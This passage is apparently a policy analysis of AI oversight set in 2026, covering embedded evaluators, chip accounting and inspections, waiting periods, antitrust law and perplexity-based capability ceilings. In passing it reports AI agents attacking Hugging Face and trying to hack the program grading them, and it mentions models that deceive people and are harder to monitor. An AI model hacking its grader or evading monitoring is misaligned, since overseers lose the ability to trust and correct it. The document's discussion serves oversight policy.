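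The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had too little time. They initially got two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The investigators had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one of them described as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Longer access would help, but six people who can see everything employees see will also have far more material than they can read.

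### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because bank supervisors sometimes work inside the institutions they oversee. American regulators keep permanent teams of examiners at the largest banks. A bank can't choose its examiners or end their stay after four months, and the law lets examiners demand records and order changes.

METR has no such powers at Anthropic, which chose its own evaluator and can presumably end the arrangement. METR's one advantage over bank examiners is that it can publish its findings, which they must usually keep confidential. Publicity is also the only pressure it can apply, so a redaction weakens an AI evaluator more than it would weaken a bank examiner, who can act on a secret finding.

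Even supervisors with legal authority can fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings against it. The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make the bank fix those they found. An evaluator who finds a problem at an AI company has even less power to get it fixed. The evaluator's report has to go to someone with the legal authority to act on it, as in Amodei's proposal for agencies that could block a model.

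The difference in numbers is also large. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell still prefers six evaluators to none, and he suggested judging Anthropic by whether it adds more as its models become more capable.

### Money, fear and trade secrets

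Evaluators need funding, and the AI companies have most of the money. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down, which raises a similar question about independence.

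Financial auditing has had the same conflict of interest for decades, because companies pay their own auditors. After Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed, Congress barred American auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A similar rule would prevent Accenture from assessing Anthropic while their joint business continues.

Donors can also pay for evaluations. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. But donors can change their minds, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model". The best arrangement is probably a compulsory fee paid to a public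 body that assigns the evaluators. One American bank regulator is already funded largely by fees on banks, and the banks don't choose their examiners.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but employees may decide that silence is safer even if they don't know who is right. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators without permission would remove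 much of the uncertainty about what they can say. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews.

The companies' strongest objection concerns trade secrets. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that the same information can be both valuable property and evidence of risk. For example, a model's architecture would be valuable to competitors, but it also partly determines whether people can read the model's reasoning. Anthropic does not share this information with METR.

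Allowing evaluators to object publicly to a redaction is a decent compromise and an improvement on earlier practice. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies could remove any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers cannot know how much is missing. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through.

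Evaluators can also leak information by accident. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, a serious breach could expose both rivals. It is better to keep sensitive material on the companies' own premises and machines, as both companies' programmes largely do, and to bar evaluators from moving straight to a competitor. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods.

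### What two governments would need to check

An agreement between the United States and China could not rely on evaluators the companies choose. Each government would want its own evidence on at least three points: whether the other country has carried out a large training run, where its advanced chips are, and whether its developers have tested a model as the agreement requires.

*Chip accounting* would start at the factories. Each advanced chip would be entered in a register, owners would report where they keep it and when they sell it, and inspectors would visit a random sample of sites to compare serial numbers. Response times could also help show where a chip is. If a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place within one millisecond, it must be within 150 kilometres of that server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The register would miss chips sold before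 it began, smuggled chips and chips from any factory that a country did not declare. It also would not record what the chips were doing.

During a *data-centre inspection*, visitors can't tell just by looking at the machines whether they are training a model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a solution in the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and the developer would keep records of each training run. Inspectors could later check that the recorded training produces the model in the snapshot. The aim is to do this without exposing the developer's model or data.

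*Reports by staff* can reveal what instruments miss. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper detailed evidence of his country's weapons programme in 1986, and then spent 18 years in prison. An agreement could give researchers a protected way to report to the inspectors and oblige both governments not to punish them. This protection would be harder to guarantee than to write down, especially in China. The October dismissals show how quickly trust can disappear even in an American company.

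Inspectors can use digital fingerprints to check that the model in use is the one an institute tested. The developer can compute a short fingerprint of the tested model file, and inspectors can compare it with the fingerprint of the file in use. If the developer changes the model, the fingerprint changes. Nobody has to see the model's contents, but inspectors need confidence that the computers are running the file they checked. A matching fingerprint also can't show whether the test was good.

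The most thorough assessment of readiness I know of is too cautious to support an early treaty that relies on these devices. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The researchers think states could eventually verify compliance this way, with enough overlap that the system could survive a single failure. But they warn that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against a determined adversary, and that the system needs safeguards against abuse. Their analysis covers only development and deployment that use thousands of advanced chips.

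A register, site visits and protected interviews could begin with existing methods. Proof of what a rival's chips have been computing will take longer.

### A reporting threshold in practice

Suppose two countries agree to report every training run that uses more than 10^26 operations. The numbers here are invented but realistic. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run at the threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as more than 30,000 American homes.

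Inspectors could easily find a site of that size. They could count the chips and work out the country's total computing capacity. If the country has 300,000 such chips, they provide 27 million chip-days in 90 days, and one run at the threshold would use about 11% of that. If inspectors can account for the use of the chips to within 5%, an unreported run of this size would leave a gap too large to explain as measurement error.

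The method weakens as countries buy more chips. With a million chips, a 5% error comes to 4.5 million chip-days, more than the entire run. Inspectors would then need better meters or would have to examine the work itself. The pattern of use can help them tell training from serving customers, because customer demand rises and falls during the day while a training run tends to be steady. But in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

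The definition of a "run" matters as much as the instruments. The table compares a rule that counts each run separately with one that adds up all the computation used to develop a model.

| What the developer does | Each run counted separately | All computation for the model counted | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model in one run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Must report | Must report | Chip accounting and a site visit |
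| Trains it in two stages of 0.6 × 10^26 each | Need not report | Must report | Records linking the two stages |
| Trains it with 0.9 × 10^26, then improves it with another 0.05 × 10^26 | Need not report | Need not report | Tests of the improved model |

Training in stages is normal practice, so a developer might do it without thinking of the treaty. In the equivalent case in banking, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and, if they know that one person made several payments in a day, must treat them as a single transaction. For AI, the developer would have to record which earlier model each stage started from. Inspectors could then add the stages together, and they would have reason to ask questions about any model with no recorded origin.

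The European Union already counts the computation used to train a model. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines include computation used to make synthetic training data as well as the main training. This wording would suit a treaty, but the EU relies on companies' own figures, which a rival government would accept less readily.

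No method of adding up computation solves the case in the last row. A short period of additional training can greatly improve a model at certain tasks, and better tools or more time to work on each problem may improve it without any new training. Both countries could therefore comply with the treaty while a dangerous improvement went unreported. The treaty would need to separately require that reported models be retested at intervals, and that smaller models be reported if their abilities passed an agreed level. Both countries would have to accept the measures used to test those abilities.

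### Inspectors and spies

A government risks more by admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre than a company does by admitting METR. The inspectors may learn how the country builds its models or where its security is weak. The US and Chinese governments would each assume that the other's team included intelligence officers, and they would probably be right.

Arms control inspections have also had to protect secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover sensitive equipment during an inspection, provided it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments that measured secret nuclear components and displayed only whether the components met an agreed standard. Monitoring devices for AI chips could likewise report only a narrow fact, such as whether a run had exceeded the threshold.

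The nuclear project is also a warning, because it ended in 2002 without leading to any regular inspections. Both sides have to examine a device's design and be able to test random copies, so that they can trust that it contains no hidden transmitter and that the host hasn't tampered with it. Chips are far more complicated than radiation detectors. Governments that may want such devices in two or three years would have to start building them together now, before either side has promised anything for the devices to check.

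## Slowing development: waiting periods and coordination between rivals

The evaluators in Amodei's plan mainly verify that companies keep their promise to slow down, which he calls *pacing*. He defines it as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this, while training and technical progress continue. Pacing therefore delays the next model without stopping its development.

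A *pause* stops work on more capable models for a set time or until developers meet some condition. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked for a six-month pause. A *ban* stops the work with no planned end. A treaty that forbade training models above a certain size would be a ban, even if people could keep the models they already had.

Anthropic's position on a pause has shifted somewhat. In June 2026 it wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers verifiably did so too. Fortune (2026) noted that this would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely.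 The second and third reasons don't depend on rivals, so they would count against a pause even if every country joined it. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. The request is fair because the answer would clarify whether Amodei wants only pacing or would want more if he thought he could get it.

### The argument for pacing

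Amodei's first premise is that AI increasingly speeds up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, but METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

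Amodei's argument doesn't depend on a runaway process, because if models arrive twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each one. That doubling would become a runaway process only if each new model sped up research by more than the remaining problems slowed it down. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic concedes today's steep curves may flatten.

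AI can speed up safety research as well, but the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the amount of time available still matters, even if AI does most or all of the alignment work. Some of the work also moves at human speed, because governments have to agree on tests and regulators have to read the results.

The second premise is that recent incidents show misalignment in practice. Amodei describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July as a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worries about agents with the same inclinations and greater abilities. Even if OpenAI mainly needed better security rather than slower research, security work also takes time. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal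 systems while it held back its next training run. The figure is Anthropic's own and doesn't show how serious the issues were, but finding so many means the company had not been keeping up with security work.

The third premise is that developers can now make good use of extra time. Amodei thinks they could not have done so in 2023, because the models were too limited for developers to learn much from them. He compares studying alignment on those models to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models can act as agents and deceive people, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

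This is a better argument for slowing down now than against having slowed down in 2023. Governments could have written an incident form or trained inspectors without a deceptive model to study, and Amodei himself now says that society needs time for public deliberation. The premise could also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since next year's models will be even better to study. The best time to slow down is when models are capable enough to show the dangerous behaviour but still weak enough to contain. The events of July make it hard to argue that this time is still far off.

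### The employees' letter

Many employees had made a similar case before Amodei did. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in late July 2026, had 1,224 signatures from staff at frontier laboratories when thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. They urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They argued that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single laboratory from slowing down by itself.

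OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The endorsements required little of the companies, since the signatories were asking governments to act and were requesting the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown.

Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Alex Zhao brought up the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. These signatories see the research every day, so their alarm is decent evidence for Amodei's first premise, but it is weaker evidence that an international framework would work, since that depends on diplomacy.

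### A wait before a model helps build its successor

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that Congress bar companies from using a new frontier model to work on its successors for 60 to 90 days, a wait that a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from accelerating. It would also give people time to study a model before it helped to build the next one.

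Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this an experiment and said the period may grow. Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt. The exemption makes sense because a new model may be the best tool for studying its own weaknesses, and stopping safety research would defeat the purpose of waiting.

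If a company took 120 days to get from one generation of models to the next, it would produce about 3.0 generations a year (365 divided by 120). If a waiting period added fully to this time, a 14-day wait would reduce the number to 2.7, and a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, would reduce it to 1.9.

A waiting period would delay the next generation of models by less than its full length, because staff can continue their research with the previous model's help. If they work at a fraction *r* of the speed they would reach with the new model, a wait of *w* days delays the next generation by *w* × (1 − *r*) days. The last column of the table assumes that *r* is 80%.

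| Wait | Generations a year if the wait adds fully | Generations a year if work continues at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 75 days | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Under the more realistic assumption, a 75-day wait slows a company about as much as a 14-day wait does in the simple case, and Anthropic's current rule makes almost no difference to its speed. The wait slows a company more when a new model is far better than the last, because *r* is then lower. This is good, because people most need time to examine a model when the jump is big.

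Very fast progress would change the calculation in a different way. If the newest model could help produce a successor in 30 days, the previous model, working at 80% of the speed, would need about 38. The company would finish the successor before it was allowed to use the newest model for research. The wait would then no longer limit how often new models appear, only how recent the models used for research can be. Congress would need a separate limit on how often companies train frontier models. Fewer generations would not necessarily mean less progress, though, because a company can make a larger improvement with each one.

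The wording would also cause trouble, because a company that improves its models in small steps could claim that no single step "advances the frontier". The line between safety work and capabilities work is blurred too. A better way of finding mistakes in a model's reasoning makes the model safer but probably also more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic draws this line itself and that outsiders can't see whether it keeps to it. Embedded evaluators could check a sample of the tasks staff gave the new model, but they would still need a written definition to judge the tasks by.

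A 14-day wait isn't long enough for much study. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring systems took three weeks, and the problems it found then had to be fixed. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow time for both testing and fixes.

The waiting period would also not restrict most other uses of a new model. The agents in July were taking a cybersecurity test, so a ban on using new models for AI research would not have stopped them. The waiting period addresses Amodei's first premise, the speed of research, but the misbehaviour in his second premise calls for testing and containment.

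### The race as a game

AI companies usually say they don't slow down on their own because whoever does will lose to someone less careful. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, after the standard game theory example in which two people each act sensibly and both end up worse off.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pace or race. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B.

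| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both paced.

If a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races, racing alone is worth 2 and racing together is worth 0. A then gets 3 instead of 2 by pacing if B paces, and 1 instead of 0 if B races, so pacing is better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the regulator caught every offender. If it catches only half of them, a penalty of 2 is worth 1 on average and pacing no longer has an advantage. Penalties therefore have to be heavier when inspection is weak.

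Bengio objects that the race is the companies' own choice. The game supports him up to a point, because the value of getting ahead alone depends partly on what a company's leaders want. If they believe their own warnings, they should see little value in being first to build a system they may not be able to control.

Suppose racing alone is worth only 2.5 to each company, with no penalty. A now prefers to pace if B paces, because 3 is more than 2.5, but still prefers to race if B races, because 2 is more than 1. The outcomes where both pace and where both race are now stable, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. A should pace if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pace. Even without penalties, evaluators would help by giving each company grounds to trust the other.

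So Bengio is right that the companies have more choice than they often suggest, but one company still can't end the race by itself. If its rival keeps racing, slowing down is still its worst option. Companies may also want to win partly because they believe it would benefit the public. Felstead notes that each laboratory might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

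Lawmakers can reduce the gain from racing by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Employees can reduce it by refusing to work for reckless companies, which is part of what Amodei calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. thezvi likes this but points out that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, so it also races to build more capable AI, which encourages the others to race.

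Unlike A and B, real companies also face this choice more than once. If A broke its word this year, B could race next year, and that prospect might deter A. But it wouldn't if A expected a single lead to decide the race permanently, as it conceivably could with fast recursive self-improvement.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

The rivals could escape the game by agreeing to slow down together, but American competition law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause in developing and releasing products could easily count as such a deal.

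Safety might not be a defence even if a court did weigh the benefits. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI companies would have to persuade a court that their case is different, perhaps because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers.

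Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself, greater if each signs a contract with a shared auditor, and greatest if the companies sign a formal agreement with one another. But the binding commitments, inspections and penalties that would make the scheme work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

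On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company behind Grok, claiming that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* explains the claim with an example about cars. A carmaker is allowed to add a safety feature before it builds its next model, but four carmakers are not allowed to agree that none of them will build a faster car for several years.

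*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Business Standard's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google made illegal AI deal* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs take this exchange as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Praising a rival's essay is far from making a binding deal, but Lehane also confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and the court will probably want to know what they discussed.

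Current and former antitrust officials doubt that the companies need an exemption from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Some senators, however, tried to add an exemption to a defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

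Much of this disagreement comes from confusing security warnings between companies with agreements on when to train or release a model. Companies can already warn one another about security flaws with little legal risk, and a 2014 policy statement by the two antitrust agencies covers similar exchanges. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily settle whether agreements on timing are legal. A law on joint research offers them only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

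A law that imposed the same waiting period on every frontier developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. It would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to pace. A promise by federal officials not to prosecute would be less useful, since state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace with very little preparation. Passing a new law would take longer, but each company can adopt its own waiting period in the meantime.

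### Too weak, too powerful, or a gift to China

Some critics do not believe that the companies want to slow down. After Anthropic's June statement, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Both objections are good reasons to prefer a legally required waiting period to a voluntary commitment, because the law would bind Anthropic whether or not Amodei was sincere.

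Mowshowitz's criticism is harder to answer. In thezvi he writes that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he would notice if it could not. A waiting period doesn't help with this, because after the 90 days the company may use the model whatever its researchers have found, unless the agency steps in. Capability thresholds are meant to address this by making further progress depend on evidence. A modest waiting period would still be worth having, because it would force the government to define a frontier model, set up inspections and decide who can order a delay, all of which a real pause would also need.

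Other critics think the proposal gives the government too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. He also fears that the leading companies would write the rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the costs of regulation would stifle new competitors.

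The waiting period is less open to these objections than most regulation, because a fixed number of days leaves officials little to decide. The danger is in the power to extend it, so Congress could require the agency to publish its reasons, limit the length of each extension and let the company appeal to a court. A wait that applied only to models that advance the frontier would mostly hold back the leaders, since a start-up still catching up could use its newest model immediately.

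In an earlier essay, Amodei had dismissed any substantial slowdown because authoritarian countries would keep going. He now estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 75-day wait extended each 120-day generation by its full length, American companies would lose about 4.6 months of their lead each year to a Chinese rival that kept up the old American pace, and a six-month lead would be gone in about 16 months. If work continued at 80% speed during the wait, they would lose only about 1.3 months a year, and the same lead would last about four and a half years.

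Neither estimate accounts for Chinese companies speeding up, or for their gains from copying American models, which would shrink if there were fewer new models to copy. Amodei would protect the American lead with export controls. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is bigger than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. But American controls don't give China a reason to slow down too. China Daily remarked that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

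The United States could therefore start with a waiting period for its own companies and offer to lengthen it if China adopted one too. Congress could also allow a shorter period if Chinese models caught up with American ones. A government institute should make that comparison, because the companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how close China was.

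## Limits on how far AI may exceed people

A waiting period limits how soon a company may use a new model to build the next one, but not how capable the next one may be. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, proposed limiting capability as well in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their post appeared a few hours after Amodei's essay on legislation, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Amodei's essay also contains a rule about capability, and two members of Congress want to ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at most or all mental work).

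### A ceiling and a series of thresholds

Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increases, and as human capabilities grow. The last condition could become a loophole if people count as more capable because they have AI to help them, since each new model would then raise the limit for its successor.

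They also want a series of capability thresholds below the ceiling. A developer could pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability (how reliably people can tell what a model is doing and why), because OpenAI has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable.

A developer could pass any threshold with good enough evidence, but the ceiling would hold back even a model whose safeguards all worked. The thresholds would take effect sooner. Altman wrote in a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the immediate term, and that society will "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

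OpenAI has a commercial reason to want shared limits. Altman and Brockman say the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they ask every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment.

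The post gives no figure for the ceiling or for any threshold, and names no body to set or enforce them. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

### Pachocki's essay

The proposed measure comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay that Jakub Pachocki published eight days earlier. Developers first *pretrain* a model by having it predict an enormous amount of text, then use other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, to bring out particular abilities. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, so he wants companies to compare models by their *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

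OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. Pachocki links its scores to what the models could do:

| Log-perplexity | Model | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | "Transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model he does not name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
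| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Further transformative capabilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki worries most that AI will start to improve pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 suddenly began to solve them one after another. He thinks a similar run of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because researchers in that field have often missed simple ideas for years. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that progress there would keep up.

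The comparison with mathematics is limited because AI research relies more on experiments, as Pachocki accepts. A model can produce a proof without running any experiments, but a new training method has to work on real chips. Pachocki also attributes OpenAI's steep progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. But AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

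He proposes that developers jointly adopt a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no figure or date. Given his own forecast, the obvious limit would be just above 0.70.

### How perplexity works

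A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next are p₁ to p_N, then:

**perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )**

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so their logarithms add up to −ln 64, or about −4.16. The average negative log-probability is therefore about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

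Suppose another company's model cuts the same text into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/8. The total probability is still 1/64, so the two models predicted the text equally well. But averaging over two tokens instead of three gives 2.08, and the perplexity is 8. The second model looks twice as uncertain only because it cuts the text into longer pieces.

Even a modest difference of this kind would matter at OpenAI's scores. If a rival's method produced 10% fewer tokens from the same text, a model that predicted the text as well as OpenAI's 0.76 model would score about 0.84. A regulator comparing the two figures would put the rival well short of the level at which OpenAI saw transformative capabilities. OpenAI's own scores may not be fully consistent over time either. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports a concern that the published graph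 may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a different method of splitting text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting *bits per byte*, which divides a model's total uncertainty by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. In the example, the total is 6 bits however the text is split into tokens, so if the text is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.5.

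Using bits per byte would still leave open which text to test on. OpenAI's figures come from predicting its own internal codebase, and a company whose models had trained on more code of that type would score better. Pachocki admits that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

Microsoft has shown that companies can compare scores if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it ran one of its own models, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test text and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's model also splits text into tokens the same way as OpenAI's. But this did not verify the scores OpenAI published for its own model. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't check those scores because they come from OpenAI's private code. An evaluator inside the company could rerun the test, but none of the four assessments OpenAI announced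 in November includes this.

### What the measure misses

Perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own graph shows similar perplexity for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so most of the progress between them came from later training and from reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built nearly everything OpenAI released through 2025.

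A limit based only on perplexity would therefore push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe because they also learn there to earn rewards in ways nobody wanted.

A limit would also give a company close to it a reason to want a higher score on the test, whereas at present a low score is something to boast about. The company could raise its score by choosing test text unlike its training data, so someone other than the developer would have to choose the text.

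The size of each step is also uncertain, because part of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. If a perfect model scored 0.60 (an illustrative figure), going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half. Equally spaced thresholds would therefore allow larger and larger gains in ability.

Still, perplexity has a practical advantage over most other measures because a developer can watch it fall during training and stop before it crosses a set limit. Developers can also estimate the final score in advance from much smaller training runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. By contrast, a test of whether a model can design a pathogen works only once someone has built a model that might be able to. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. Mowshowitz wants every frontier laboratory to publish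 its scores, even if at first people can compare only models from the same company.

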